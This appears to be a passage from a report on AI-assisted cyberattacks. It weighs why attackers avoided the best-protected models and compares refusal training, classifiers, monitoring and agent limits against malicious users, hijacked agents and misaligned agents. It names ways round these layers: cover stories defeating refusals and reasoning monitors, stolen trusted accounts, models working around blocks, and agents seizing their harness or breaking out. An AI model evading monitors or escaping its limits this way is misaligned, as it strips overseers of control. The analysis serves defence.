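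Results still differ on who gains most from AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained considerably from AI, while less skilled teams did worse. The results of RAND's trial weakly suggested the opposite, but the competition teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed in other ways. The competition also predates the newest agents, which need less help from users.

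### Why attackers didn't use Fable or Mythos

The best evidence from real attacks is that Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most strongly protected models, Fable and Mythos, between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers it caught used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic points to the safeguards on Fable and Mythos, but other explanations are possible.

Because of its June release and the export controls that followed, Fable was available to the public for only about 65 of the 274 days. Anthropic's collection describes six groups of cyberattackers. At that rate, about 1.4 groups would be expected in 65 days, with roughly a one in four chance of seeing none, even if every group used Fable whenever it could. The calculation is rough, because groups may work for weeks and use several models, but it shows that two months without a case is weak evidence. Mythos was available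 for longer, but only to selected organisations.

Price probably mattered less. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models. If it used as many tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for), a simulated attack that cost AISI $85 with Opus would cost about $170 with Fable. A criminal demanding more than $1 million could easily pay that, and one using stolen keys would pay nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has since listed a lower price of $8 per million input tokens, down from $10.

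Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. The 30-day records it kept for Fable and Mythos 5 made long campaigns harder to hide. But someone who used Fable for one difficult exploit and a cheaper model for everything else would leave much less to find. Investigators may still discover more activity from August.

The simplest explanation is that most attackers didn't need Fable. They succeeded with ordinary models, stolen passwords and familiar flaws. But some wanted more capable models. One criminal sought an unreleased Claude model, and Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up.

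Easier alternatives and short availability together could explain most of the absence. The safeguards probably helped too, and Zhipu's case is direct evidence that they can turn away a capable opponent. But Zhipu then used other models, so some of what the safeguards prevented on Fable happened elsewhere. Anthropic could roughly estimate how often people switch, at least among its own models, by checking what they do on Opus after Fable blocks them.

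### Measures against each source of attack

The measures also differ in how well they work against malicious users, hijacked agents and misaligned agents.

| Measure | Malicious user | Hijacked agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stops many plain requests, but a cover story can defeat it | Helps if the model recognises the planted instruction | Unreliable, because the model that refuses is also the one misbehaving |
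| Classifiers | Strong on the best-protected models, but absent from private copies of open-weight models | Can block hacking, but may miss an ordinary-looking email with stolen data | Can block hacking, though models have occasionally worked around blocks |
| Trusted access | Keeps the strongest capabilities from most strangers | Little help, because the agent already has its user's access | Little help, and approved users' agents face fewer blocks |
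| Monitoring and closing accounts | Mainly prevents repeat attacks | A pause helps, but a ban punishes the victim | Works well while the reasoning is readable, but a ban leaves the model unchanged |
| Limits on the agent | Little help if the attacker runs the harness | Strong, because the operator wants them | Strong unless the agent breaks out |
| Patches and second logins at the victim | Help whichever model the attacker uses | Help less if the agent already has access | Protect outside companies the agent tries to enter |

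Switching is mainly a problem with malicious users. An outsider whose planted instructions fail can look for a less protected agent, but a misaligned agent can't take its task to another company's model. It can try another route within the same task, as OpenAI's agents did. If a measure blocks those routes too, the reduction measured in one company's tests should apply almost fully to the total harm from misaligned agents. OpenAI's harness, which at best made break-ins over a hundred times rarer, could remove nearly all the risk from misaligned agents for customers who use it. It would reduce the risk from criminals far less, because they can choose another harness.

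### One failure that defeats several layers

Suppose a provider has three layers of protection, and each misses 10 percent of attacks. If they fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. Now suppose 1 percent of attacks come through stolen accounts that bypass every layer. About 11 attacks in 1,000 then succeed, ten of them through stolen accounts. Halving each layer's miss rate would only lower the total to about ten, because the stolen accounts would still work.

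A stolen trusted account can come close to this. It has already passed the identity check, its classifiers allow exploit writing, and the monitor treats scanning networks and breaking into systems as normal use. The provider's best remaining chance of catching the misuse is to notice a sudden change, such as a testing firm's account being used to attack companies in another country.

Other failures affect several layers too. A convincing cover story can defeat both refusals and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. An attacker who switches to a downloaded open-weight model avoids all of a provider's layers. An agent that gains control of its own harness may defeat both its network limits and its approval steps.

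Layers are more likely to fail independently when they depend on different information and different organisations run them. A jailbreak that gets past Anthropic's classifier doesn't give the attacker a Harrow employee's physical key. Harrow's defences also work against attackers who have switched models. If second logins and faster patches halved the chance of success for every attack in the switching example, the number of successful attacks would fall from 37 to 18.5, and the total reduction in harm would rise from 63 to 81.5 percent.
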